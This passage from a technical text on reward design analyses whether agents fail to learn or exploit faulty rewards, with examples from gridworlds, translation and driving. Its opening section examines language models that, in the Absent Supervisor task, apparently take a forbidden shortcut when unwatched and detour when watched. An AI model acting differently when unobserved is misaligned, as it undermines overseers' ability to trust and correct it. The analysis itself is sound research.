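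Comparing the rewards separately for each kind of episode reveals both faults. When the supervisor is present, the detour earns 41 and the shortcut 17, so an agent that takes the shortcut has failed to learn. When the supervisor is absent, the detour still earns 41 but the shortcut earns 47, so the reward wrongly favours the shortcut. The separate comparison works because the agent can see whether the supervisor is present and act accordingly. If it couldn't, it would have to choose one route for both cases, and the detour would be optimal.

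The table also shows why the starting conditions have to match. In a sample of ten episodes, the supervisor has about a 5% chance of being absent in eight or more. With exactly eight absences, always taking the shortcut averages 41, the same as the detour, so the comparison does not reveal the failure to learn.

These rules also explain why the written reward was about 15 points higher than the true reward in Çağatan and Zhao's training runs. The two rewards were about 25 and 10 in two of the three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, and about 40 and 25 with a 14-billion-parameter model. A model that takes the shortcut whenever the supervisor is absent incurs a hidden penalty of 30 points in half of the episodes, or 15 points per episode on average.

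The results for large models not trained on the task support this explanation. Çağatan and Zhao tested four such models for 100 episodes each, divided among five seeds. If each seed had 20 episodes, every unwatched crossing should add 30/20 = 1.5 points to that seed's gap. All 20 gaps they report are whole multiples of 1.5. The summed gaps correspond to between 45 and 57 unwatched crossings per model, close to the roughly 50 episodes in which the supervisor would have been absent.

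The 7-billion and 14-billion models can behave differently even though the gap is the same for both. The smaller model's scores of 25 and 10 are each 7 points below the scores for always taking the shortcut, so it may be taking the shortcut every time but wasting some steps or occasionally failing to reach the goal. Other combinations of mistakes could produce the same averages.

The larger model's scores are harder to explain that way. An agent that always takes the shortcut averages at most 17 on the true reward, however many episodes have a supervisor. This model averaged about 25, so it must have taken the detour in at least a third of its episodes. The 15-point gap suggests that it almost always took the shortcut when unwatched, so the detours were probably in the watched episodes. An agent that takes the shortcut only when unwatched averages 44 on the written reward, compared with 32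 for one that always takes it. This model averaged 40, so it would have taken the shortcut in at most a third of the watched episodes.

The most likely explanation is that the larger model had learned to take the detour when watched. This is an inference from approximate averages, because Çağatan and Zhao do not report how often each model took each route. They interpret the result differently, writing that the model settles on the shortcut before it discovers the safer policy. The larger model's training run had also not fully converged. If training continued until the model maximized the written reward, its scores should rise to 44 and 29, which would leave the gap at 15.

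Leike and colleagues report the same behaviour in the older agents in their gridworld paper. Both algorithms they tested learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. Those agents were smaller and simpler than the language models, which suggests that the behaviour comes from the reward.

Average return alone barely distinguishes the larger language model from the intended behaviour. The model averages about 40 and the intended behaviour 41, even though the two probably take different routes in half of the episodes. Noise or a few wasted steps could explain such a small difference, and only the separate comparisons show what is wrong.

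### When there is no reference

When a task has no expert to copy, a designer can often write out a short sequence of actions by hand and calculate its reward, as with the routes in Absent Supervisor. If the agent succeeded even once by accident during training, the engineer can also replay those actions from the training log and score them. Replaying them several times matters when the task involves chance, because the best episode out of thousands tends to be a lucky one.

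Comparing the agent's reward with a separate measure of success can also suggest whether the reward is at fault. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes automatic checks on shaping rewards written by a language model. One check raises a warning when the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the agent completes the task less than 20% of the time, because the agent may be collecting shaping rewards without finishing. Another flags shaping as possibly too weak to guide the agent when the average shaped reward is below 0.1 and the agent completes the task less than 10% of the time. The paper calls the first check a heuristic, "not proof of reward hacking", and reports false alarms in some environments.

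After the first warning, the engineer still needs the return of at least one successful episode to tell whether the reward is wrong or the agent has failed to learn. Suppose an agent averages a return of 0.6 and rarely finishes the task. If a successful episode earns 1.5, the reward favours success and the agent has failed to learn it. If a successful episode earns 0.5, the reward favours not finishing. The agent's few successful episodes can provide this return.

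If the task is small enough, the engineer can compute the optimal policy directly instead of using a reference, as Jueng did for the grid with the pit. This also shows whether the designer would want the best policy under the written reward, which the return comparison does not show.

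## Computing the best possible policy and comparing the agent with it

To compute an optimal policy, a program needs the rules of the task, which specify what each action leads to in each state and what reward follows. With these rules, it doesn't need to explore, so it can't overlook a goal just because it never reached it. The standard method for small tasks is value iteration.

### Value iteration

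Value iteration keeps a number V(s) for each state, which estimates the best return available from that state onward. Every estimate starts at zero, and the estimates for states that end the episode stay there. The program then applies this rule to each of the other states:

V(s) ← max [r + γV(s′)]

Here r and s′ are the reward and the next state, as in Q-learning, and the maximum runs over the available actions. If an action can have several outcomes, the program averages the expression in brackets over them, weighted by their probabilities. The program repeats its pass through all the states, called a sweep, until the numbers stop changing. In each state, an optimal policy then takes an action that gives the maximum.

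If each sweep uses only the numbers from the sweep before it, V(s) after n sweeps is the highest return that an agent could collect in n steps. In Jueng's grid with a pit reward of +5, the number for the start cell changes as follows:

| Sweeps completed | Value of the start cell | Best behaviour within that many steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.29 | Walk without reaching anything |
| 4 to 7 | 4.00 | Walk into the nearest pit |
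| 8 or more | 6.38 | Walk to the goal |

Every cell has its final value by the eighth sweep. An engineer who stopped after seven sweeps would wrongly conclude that the pit was the best the agent could do. Jueng ran the sweeps until the values had settled to within 10⁻¹².

In tasks with chance events or endless loops, the values may approach their limits without ever reaching them. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so making the error a thousand times smaller takes up to 135 sweeps with γ = 0.95 and up to 688 with γ = 0.99.

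Many states have more than one optimal action. From the start of the grid, for example, moving right and moving down can both begin an eight-step route to the goal. Jueng therefore counts the agent's choice as correct if it matches any optimal action. Comparing it with only one of them would count some correct choices as mistakes.

### The pit at +5 and at +20

In this grid it is also possible to check the answer by hand. The goal route earns 6.38, as calculated earlier. The route to the nearest pit has three ordinary steps and then the pit reward R:

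−0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) + 0.95³ × R = −0.285 + 0.857R

Setting the two returns equal, with unrounded coefficients, gives R = 7.774, the same threshold that Jueng found numerically. After three steps the agent can be next to the pit and five steps from the goal. Continuing to the goal from there gives a return of 7.774, so entering the pit is better only if its reward is higher than that. No cell next to a pit is more than five steps from the goal, so below the threshold entering a pit is the wrong choice everywhere on the grid.

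After 600 episodes of training, every run in Jueng's experiment ended in a pit at both +5 and +20. At +5, the agent missed more than a third of the return it could have earned, so the learning failed. At +20, value iteration gives the same policy that the agent learned, so the learning worked and the reward is wrong.

The diagnosis is less clear close to the threshold. At R = 7.7 the pit route earns 6.32, about 1% less than the goal route. That difference is too small to call an agent's choice of the pit route an optimization failure, and also too small to rely on to make an agent choose the goal.

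By a rough calculation, the +5 agent seldom gets past the pit and on to the goal. It takes a random action on 30% of its steps, so it has a 7.5% chance of making any particular move that its policy doesn't favour. Few episodes get past the pit to a cell three steps from the goal. If one does, and the policy still points back toward the pit, the chance that the agent goes straight to the goal is 0.075³, or about 1 in 2,400.

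Reaching the goal once might not be enough either, because the first arrival raises the estimate for the last step only to 3. Once the agent has learned the way to the pit, turning back from the cell just before the goal is worth 4.32, so the agent would need to reach the goal from that cell a second time before it preferred the goal.

With the default pit reward of −10, the same algorithm with the same settings learns to reach the goal. Changing the reward to +5 therefore caused the misbehaviour by making the task harder to learn, without changing which policy is best.

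### Search errors and model errors in translation

An exact optimum can sometimes be computed for much larger systems. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) did this for neural machine translation in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. Such a model assigns a probability to each possible next word, including an end-of-sentence marker. A translation's score is the sum of the log probabilities of its words and end marker, and the program searches for the translation with the highest score.

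A translation program can't try every possible translation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words or word pieces, there are more possible translations of up to 20 words than atoms in the observable universe. Most programs therefore use beam search, which builds translations word by word and keeps only a fixed number of the best partial ones.

Stahlberg and Byrne found a way to search exactly. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so every added word lowers the score. Once a partial translation scores below some complete translation, the program can discard it, because nothing that begins with it can score higher than the complete one. By starting from the score that beam search had found, the program could discard enough possibilities to find the best-scoring translation for all 2,169 English sentences in a standard English–German test.

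Machine translation researchers call it a search error when the program misses the best-scoring translation and a model error when the scores favour a bad one. These are the same two faults as in Ng's speech recognition example. The model learned the score from human translations rather than having it written by hand. The program also searches each time it translates a sentence, whereas an agent is trained beforehand.

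| Search method | Quality (BLEU) | Sentences with a search error | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the likeliest word each time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 partial translations | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

BLEU measures a translation's overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. For just over half of the sentences, the translation with the highest model score was empty. Beam search never returned an empty translation, so it made a search error on all of those sentences. About nine in ten of its search errors prevented an empty translation.

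An engineer who knew only that beam search failed to find the highest-scoring translation for 57.7% of sentences might have asked for a better search, which would have ruined the translations. Even keeping 100 partial translations during the search, which cut the share of search errors only to 53.6%, lowered BLEU because the translations became too short.

Weak optimization can hide a bad objective in reinforcement learning too. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, only the larger networks learned to block the merging cars. If an agent behaves acceptably but earns much less reward than the optimal policy would, it is worth checking what the optimal policy does before improving the training.

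Stahlberg and Byrne also found empty translations with three other model designs. Even the best of these gave its highest score to an empty translation for 25.8% of sentences. For sentences longer than 40 words or word pieces, the highest-scoring translation was nearly always empty.

Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, found two causes. One is label smoothing, a common training technique that keeps a model from becoming overconfident by lowering the probability of correct words. In their German–English model, it lowered the average score per word of a human translation from −0.40 to −0.51. A 20-word translation therefore fell from about −8.0, better than the empty translation's −8.94, to about −10.2, worse than the empty translation's −9.41. With label smoothing, the empty translation scores better than an average translation of 19 words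 or more. Each word lowers the total score and stopping prevents further losses, as drowning did for the language models on the island, except that here stopping does get the best score.

The other cause is that all sentences end with the same marker. Because the marker is so common, the model gives it some probability even as the first word, where it never appeared in training. When Shi and colleagues gave each sentence length its own end marker, the share of empty German–English translations in a very wide beam search fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. They changed the model that produces the scores and kept the search the same.

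Simpler repairs worked less well. Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be longer than a quarter of the original, but many of the best-scoring translations were still far too short. Dividing each score by the sentence length brought the lengths back to normal. However, on the sentences where they could test this, exact search with the correction reached a BLEU of 36.4, while ordinary beam search without it reached 37.0.

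### Later work on the best-scoring translation

Eikema and Aziz (2020) argue in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that the model may be sound and that the mistake is to look for its single most probable translation. When they sampled translations from models, choosing each word at random according to its probability, the samples resembled human translations fairly well in length and wording, and few were empty. A long sentence has so many good translations that each gets only a tiny probability, so a bad translation can easily be more probable than any one of them and still be rare. Eikema and Aziz suggest choosing the candidate most similar, on average, to the model's other samples, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding.

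The dispute is about what to repair. If the model is wrong, it needs different training, as in Shi and colleagues' experiment. If Eikema and Aziz are right, the model can stay as it is, and the program should look for something other than the most probable output. Either way, a better search for the most probable output would make the results worse.

The replacement objective can also be flawed. Minimum Bayes risk decoding often measures similarity with a learned quality metric. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) found that learned metrics overrate translations chosen this way, compared with human ratings, even when one metric chooses the translation and another grades it. People gave higher ratings to translations chosen using several metrics together.

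*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that even a perfectly trained model can give its highest score to a bad output. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead. Each good abstract then has a probability of about 1/2¹⁰⁰ and each bad text has ε/10, so a bad text scores highest unless ε is below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. With one bad example in a trillion, a bad text would still score highest, but sampling from the model would almost never produce one.

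Yoshida and colleagues also repeated the exact search on newer models. The best-scoring output was empty for 58% of inputs to a Chinese–English translation model and 71% of prompts to LLaMA-7B, a general language model. For two versions of LLaMA-7B trained further to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 8%. When they searched for the best-scoring translation of a fixed length, up to 12 words or word pieces, the results were nearly always fluent and relevant when there was room for a full sentence. This supports the view that the models had learned to translate but gave empty outputs higher scores than good translations.

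The problem also depends on the task. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) applied exact search to translation and grammar correction, using the same type of model for both. A sentence has few acceptable corrections, so the probability is less spread out than in translation. Beam search always found the best-scoring correction when it kept more than ten candidates, and wider beams did not reduce quality. In translation, quality peaked at four candidates and then fell sharply.

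Wider beams don't always hurt translation either. *Salute the Classic* (2024) tested translators built on Llama 2 and concluded that the old beam search problem may not apply to them. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), a beam of seven improved translation from English into about half of the 124 languages tested. Good results with these modest beams don't show that the best-scoring translation is good, because only an exact search is guaranteed to find that translation.

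In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) varied the objective while keeping the search the same. Language models solved reasoning problems by proposing several candidates for each step and keeping those with the highest scores. When a separate model trained to judge such steps scored the candidates, beam search with a width of four improved accuracy over no search by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points in three models. When the model's own confidence in its text was the score, the same search made no difference to one model and lowered the accuracy of the others by 5.4 and 3.9 points. The 5.4-point drop has a standard error of about 3.6, so it is weak evidence of harm, but the contrast between the two kinds of score is clear.

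Dalal and colleagues attribute the harm to noise. Suppose one candidate out of n is correct, its score is higher than the others' by Δ on average, and random noise with standard deviation σ affects every score. The highest wrong score will then exceed the correct one on average once n is greater than about

1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

If Δ is twice σ, this happens at about nine candidates. Even then, the candidate with the highest score is more likely to be correct than one picked at random. This noise can explain why a wider search stops helping, but it can't make the result worse than no search. If the drops in accuracy are real, the confidence score must have systematically favoured some wrong steps, as the translation score favoured short sentences.

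### When nobody can compute the optimum

Most tasks have too many states for value iteration, and few have scores that allow the shortcut used in translation. An engineer can still search for a policy with as high a return as possible and compare that return with the agent's, as with a reference behaviour. If the best policy found is unwanted and earns at least as much as the best example of the intended behaviour, the reward is misspecified. If the search finds nothing better than the agent's behaviour, the agent may still be far from the optimum, and the reward may still be wrong.

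Planners are useful for this when a simulator exists. A planner tries out sequences of actions in the simulator, carries out the beginning of the best one, then plans again. *Predictive Sampling* (Howell, Gileadi and colleagues, 2022) describes software that controls simulated robots this way in real time. The user writes the objective, and the planner optimizes it without first training a policy. An engineer could give such a planner the agent's written reward and see what behavior results.

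A planner can miss the optimum if it doesn't look far enough ahead. In the +5 grid, a planner that looks only four to seven steps ahead will walk into the pit, for the same reason that value iteration gives the wrong answer after seven sweeps. A planner that reads the exact state of the simulator may have an unfair advantage over the agent, like the pilot who can see the ground.

Writing a scripted policy, like the routes in Absent Supervisor, often takes less work than computing the best one. In Jueng's grid, a script of the eight moves to the goal would have been enough for both diagnoses, though only value iteration rules out a third policy that does better. Someone who already knows a good solution has to write the script, so this method is least useful where nobody would expect the best behaviour.

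Another option is to shrink the task until exact computation is possible. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) used exact answers to separate the sources of error in Q-learning. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) worked on a much larger scale, listing every state of 155 tasks without chance events, some with tens of millions of states. The tasks came from Atari games, the Procgen game collection and a set of gridworlds. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 95 of them. Some of its policies in the other 60 may have been nearly optimal, but the result shows that training can't be assumed to reach the exact optimum, even in short versions of familiar games.

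Laidlaw and colleagues also found a property of tasks that helps predict whether PPO will succeed. In 104 of the tasks, an agent could act optimally by choosing whichever action would be best if all its later actions were random. PPO succeeded in 80 of these tasks, but in only 15 of the 51 without the property. The +5 grid lacks the property because an agent next to the pit would do best to step in if all its later moves were random.

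To keep the calculations manageable, they limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps. Such a limit can change which policy is best. If episodes in the +5 grid lasted at most seven steps, the agent couldn't reach the goal and going to the pit would be optimal, so an engineer studying the shortened version would wrongly blame the reward when the real cause was failed learning. An exact result for a smaller version applies to the full task only if both versions have the same competing behaviours, ranked in the same order.

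The most common substitute is probably the best result from many long training runs. A single run with a clearly higher return shows that the others fell short, as long as the score comes from fresh episodes and isn't due to luck. Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that none fell short. In Jueng's ten runs at +5, nothing in even the best result indicated that the goal was worth more.

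To show that an agent is close to the optimum, an engineer needs an upper limit on the reward any policy can earn. The rules of the task sometimes provide one, as they did in Boat Race, where no policy can earn more than 25 points in 50 steps. An engineer can also find a limit by solving an easier version of the task. Suppose a delivery robot averages 9.5 points per trip, and value iteration shows that the best policy on a map with no traffic averages 10. If traffic can only slow the robot down, no policy can average more than 10 on the real roads, so the robot earns at least 95% of the optimum. If it still does something unwanted, better training could add at most half a point per trip.

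## Checking the reward function without training an agent

Computing the best policy requires a small task or a good planner, but an engineer can often find a fault in a reward function by hand. She imagines a few ways an episode could go, calculates the return of each, and ranks them. If a clearly worse episode has a higher return than a better one, the reward function contains an error, regardless of which learning algorithm is used.

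Knox and colleagues turned this idea into eight "sanity checks" and applied them to 19 papers on self-driving, ten of which they studied closely. Failing any of the first four checks reveals a problem with the reward, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of a problem | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping; none of the 8 studied closely discussed a guarantee |
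| 2. Order of preference | A clearly worse trip earns more than a better one | 7 of 9 rank a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Risk | The reward accepts more risk than people do | 9 of 9 |
| 4. Learnable loophole | Trained agents repeat unwanted behaviour that earns reward | No blatant cases |
| 5. Missing attribute | The reward leaves out an outcome that matters | No count |
| 6. Redundant attribute | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
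| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusted the reward until the agent behaved well | All 8 whose authors described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as the discount | 9 of 10 |

The fourth check does need a trained agent, because it starts from observed behaviour. Knox and colleagues suggest editing the observed episode just enough to remove the unwanted behaviour, then comparing the returns of the two versions. The fifth and sixth checks need only a list of outcomes. A reward for progress alone does not penalise harsh braking that makes passengers uncomfortable. A reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs penalises damage to the car twice.

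For the first check, the engineer looks for terms that reward a method rather than an outcome. Reward functions in the driving papers included terms for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or not changing lanes. Each is usually sensible, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, part of the documentation for the driving simulator highway-env, describes a reward that leaves out safe distances. The car should still learn to keep its distance because the vehicle ahead could brake at any time, provided the penalty for a crash is large enough.

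### A crash or a parked car

Knox and colleagues calculated returns for three imagined trips: one that succeeds, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. They assumed that anyone would rather leave the car parked than set off toward a certain crash. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the calculation, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, where safety matters less.)

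The reward published with CARLA, another driving simulator, gives one point per metre of progress. Knox and colleagues estimate that a successful one-kilometre trip earns 1,003 points, a crash halfway earns 501 and staying parked earns 0. Total damage to the car subtracts 0.00002 points, the same as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

The reward still ranks the successful trip first, so it is misspecified if judged by how it ranks trips, but the policy that maximizes it may be sound. As with the delivery robot, that depends on whether a safe policy is available.

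Simple reward terms can also rank behaviors in a doubtful order. Suppose a reward measures progress as the fraction of the route completed. One taxi service always drops its passengers off halfway, while another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 0.5, but Knox and colleagues write that they would much prefer the second for their own commutes.

### How many crashes a reward accepts

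Two of the nine rewards put the three trips in the right order. To test them further, Knox and colleagues asked how likely a crash would have to be before staying parked became the better choice. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds, with a crash halfway otherwise. The reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash at that point:

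p/(1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(parked)]

One of the two rewards comes from work by Isele and colleagues (2018) on crossing road junctions. It gives −0.01 for each 0.2-second step, −10 for a crash and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed a 20-metre crossing that takes four seconds, with a time limit of 20 seconds.

| Trip | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
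| Success | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Parked until time runs out | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |
| Crash halfway | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |

The ratio is 9.1/1.8, or about 5.06, so p is about 0.835. Under this reward, a car that crashes once for every five successful crossings scores about as well as one that stays put. Counting the half-crossing that ends in the crash, the car covers about 5.56 × 20 metres, or 0.11 km, per collision.

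The other reward, for driving through crowds, requires about 1.02 km per collision. (Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71 for it, but the terms they list add up to about −2,342, which is the value that gives their result.)

For comparison, they plotted collision rates for American drivers aged 16–17 and 50–60, along with a rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. They assumed that a drunk teenager crashes 37 times as often as a sober one, or roughly once every 2,000 km rather than once every 75,000 km. None of the nine rewards required driving as safely as the drunk teenager, and even the strictest would accept 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as the drunk teenager has.

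The comparison is rough because the human figures cover police-reported collisions on all kinds of road, and junctions are more dangerous per kilometre than most roads. The result also depends on the time limit. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds at junctions where the view was blocked. If nothing else changed, staying parked would then lose 3 points, and crossing would score as well as staying parked even with one crash for every 1.9 successful crossings. Assumptions like these change the result by a factor of a few, so most of the gap remains.

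A crash penalty this low can also make the optimal policy a bad one. In the junction task, crossing one second faster earns 0.05 more points, and a crash scores about 11 points less than a success. Crossing one second faster therefore raises the expected reward as long as it adds fewer than about one crash per 220 crossings. If such a trade is available, an agent that learns perfectly will make it, which most people would call reckless.

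One argument for a low crash penalty is that a high one could keep the agent from learning. The junction reward's penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10 to require even the drunk teenager's crash rate. With a penalty that high, an agent that still drives badly would do best by staying parked, and might never gather the experience it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues reply that the learning method should solve this problem, perhaps by starting from a better policy, or by raising a small crash penalty to its true value as the agent improves. They think the true reward describes the task, so it should not depend on how well the agent currently drives.

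### Loops that pay

An agent can sometimes collect a shaping reward repeatedly by going in circles. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If the reward were one point per metre of approach, a circle with a 20-metre radius would earn about 40 points per lap without bringing the bicycle any nearer to the goal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a similar example of a soccer robot that earns extra reward for touching the ball, so it "vibrates" against the ball and never tries to score.

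The cure comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher nearer the goal. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem says that adding F to any reward function leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The reason is that the terms cancel. Without discounting, a move that raises the potential by 3 earns 3 points and the move back loses them, so any loop adds exactly zero. With discounting, the total over T steps is

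F(s₀,s₁) + γF(s₁,s₂) + … + γᵀ⁻¹F(sᵀ⁻¹,sᵀ) = γᵀΦ(sᵀ) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign at the same discount. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy that starts in s₀. The shaping therefore shifts all returns from that state equally, so a policy that was 2 points below the best remains 2 points below it.

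Klassen (2016) gives a small example in slides on the theorem. A bicycle starts at one end of a row of four positions, with the goal just beyond the other end. Each step earns −1 point, except the final step, which reaches the goal and earns 100. The designer adds 3 points for each of the three earlier steps toward the goal. Moving one position forward and back now earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, and without discounting or a time limit the bicycle can repeat this forever. If the same 3 points come from a potential, the step back subtracts them, and the two steps total −2 points, as they did before the bonus.

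When an episode can end, the discounted potential of its final state, γᵀΦ(sᵀ), does not vanish and may differ between endings. If the potential is high near the goal and the program keeps the usual potential for final states, a car that crashes near the goal receives a bonus for being close. Setting the potential of every final state to zero prevents this, so an engineer who finds a potential-based term in the code should check how it treats the last step.

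Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, may make a bad policy optimal unless more is known about the task. Some of these changes are still harmless in a particular task. In Klassen's row, with the fixed bonus of 3 and a discount factor of 0.99, going to the goal returns about 103 and moving back and forth forever returns about 51. With a discount factor of 0.999, the returns are about 106 and 501, so moving back and forth becomes the better policy. The engineer therefore has to compare the returns for her own task.

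### Endings that pay

Rewards given at every step can also encourage an agent to end an episode early or prolong it. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning algorithms, includes a task with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third, which ends the episode. It should keep alternating if the reward is +1 per step and move to the third state immediately if the reward is −1 per step.

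Most tasks also have a reward for finishing properly. Suppose each ordinary step costs c, the agent can end the episode on its next step for a final reward E, and the goal is n steps away and worth G. Without discounting, going to the goal returns G − c(n − 1), because the last step brings G instead of a cost. Ending immediately is better when E is larger than that, which means

c > (G − E)/(n − 1)

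In Jueng's grid with the default rewards, an agent beside the nearest pit is five steps from the goal. Falling in gives −10 and reaching the goal gives +10, so the goal is worth 20 points more but takes four more steps. The pit is therefore the better choice only if the penalty per step is more than 5 points, or about 4.9 with the discount of 0.95. The actual penalty is 0.1, which is far too small to make the pit the better choice. An agent that still ends episodes early with these rewards has failed to learn.

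The threshold falls when success is uncertain. If the agent's best attempt reaches the goal with probability q, and otherwise ends after the same number of steps with reward E, then ending at once is better when c > q(G − E)/(n − 1). With a one-in-five chance of success, the undiscounted threshold drops from 5 points to 1. A step cost that is safe in an easy version of a task can therefore make giving up optimal in a harder one.

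A designer can choose a failure penalty that makes every failure score worse than any success. In *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024), a policy tries to solve a problem with few calls to a compute-intensive simulator, up to a limit of L. Each call subtracts 1 point. If this were the only reward term, the policy could get the maximum return of zero by never calling the simulator, without solving the problem. The designers therefore added a penalty of (L − l) + 1 for an episode that fails after l calls. Every failure now totals −L − 1, one point less than a success that uses all L calls.

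This puts every success above every failure, but a policy that risks failure can still earn more on average than one that always succeeds. If L is 100, a policy that always succeeds after 100 calls earns −100, while one that makes a single call and succeeds half the time averages (−1 − 101)/2 = −51. If failures matter a great deal, the penalty has to be larger still, as with crashes.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) warns that papers give too little attention to the danger of combining negative rewards with episodes that can end early. It suggests a penalty for ending early or an "alive bonus" for every step that doesn't end the episode. But if the bonus exceeds the step cost, the agent may have a reason to delay. With a net gain of k per step, an agent next to a goal worth G does better by waiting when k > (1 − γ)G, which in Jueng's grid means any k above half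 a point.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested a method that learns its reward from demonstrations. When the learned rewards were always positive, episodes ran to the time limit in every environment and the agents failed the task. Always-negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In a task where episodes could also end in other ways, they produced shorter episodes and fewer successes than rewards that could take either sign.

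*Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained simulated walkers with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step and tested them without the bonus. The walkers trained with a bonus of 1 did best. With a bonus of 5, they collected the bonus and neglected the other terms in the reward. With no bonus, they had trouble discovering how to walk, which is a failure of learning. A designer could have used arithmetic to predict that a bonus of 5 might dominate the reward, but not that a bonus of 0 would make walking so hard to learn.

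### Comparing a reward with human judgement

The checks so far compare a few behaviours whose order is obvious. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced, extends this to a longer list. A person ranks a set of recorded episodes, or mixtures of them. A program ranks the same set by return and counts the pairs on which the two rankings agree:

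σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the coefficient with a car. A successful drive returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A risky policy that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise crashes averages 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer staying parked. The two rankings match on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

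Rescaling the reward by a positive factor does not change the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping doesn't change it either in tasks that never end, as long as the episodes in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return, where Φ is the potential function and s₀ is the starting state, so this term could differ between the two episodes if their starting states had different distributions.

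The episodes need to show varied behaviour, because ranking only similar episodes can miss faults in how the reward ranks other behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues used episodes from agents partly trained on different rewards, but human demonstrations would also work. In their test task, scores from 12 episodes correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

They then asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid in which an agent must find food and water. When participants saw only the reward functions and the expert's ranking, they picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they also saw the coefficient, they were right 93% of the time and reported a lower mental workload. The test favoured the coefficient because the "expert" ranking came from the same measure of success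 that the researchers used to judge the trained agents. A real expert's ranking would contain mistakes and take time to produce.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) followed up with a harder task. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. All saw the returns of 15 pairs of episodes and knew which episode in each pair a human judge preferred. Six also saw the coefficient after each change to the weights. Agents trained on these six participants' final rewards landed on target 63% of the time, against 20% for the other five. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, although the difference passed a one-sided significance test (p = 0.042). Participants who saw the coefficient had about 30% less workload,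 but they changed their weights almost as often as the others, 44 times on average compared with 50.

The coefficient can also be used to grade rewards written by a language model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked Gemini 3 to write rewards for tasks that Pan and colleagues had used. Gemini's reward for giving insulin safely scored only 0.21, even with a description from a model that had read the true reward's code. It scored 1.00 on a traffic reward that was simply average speed. The insulin score rose to 0.84 when Gemini instead used the description to judge pairs of imagined outcomes and a program fitted a reward to those judgements.

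Other researchers have proposed distance measures between two reward functions. Muslimani and colleagues point out that these need a true reward for comparison, which a designer usually doesn't have. She can still use them to check how far a modified reward has moved from one she already trusts.

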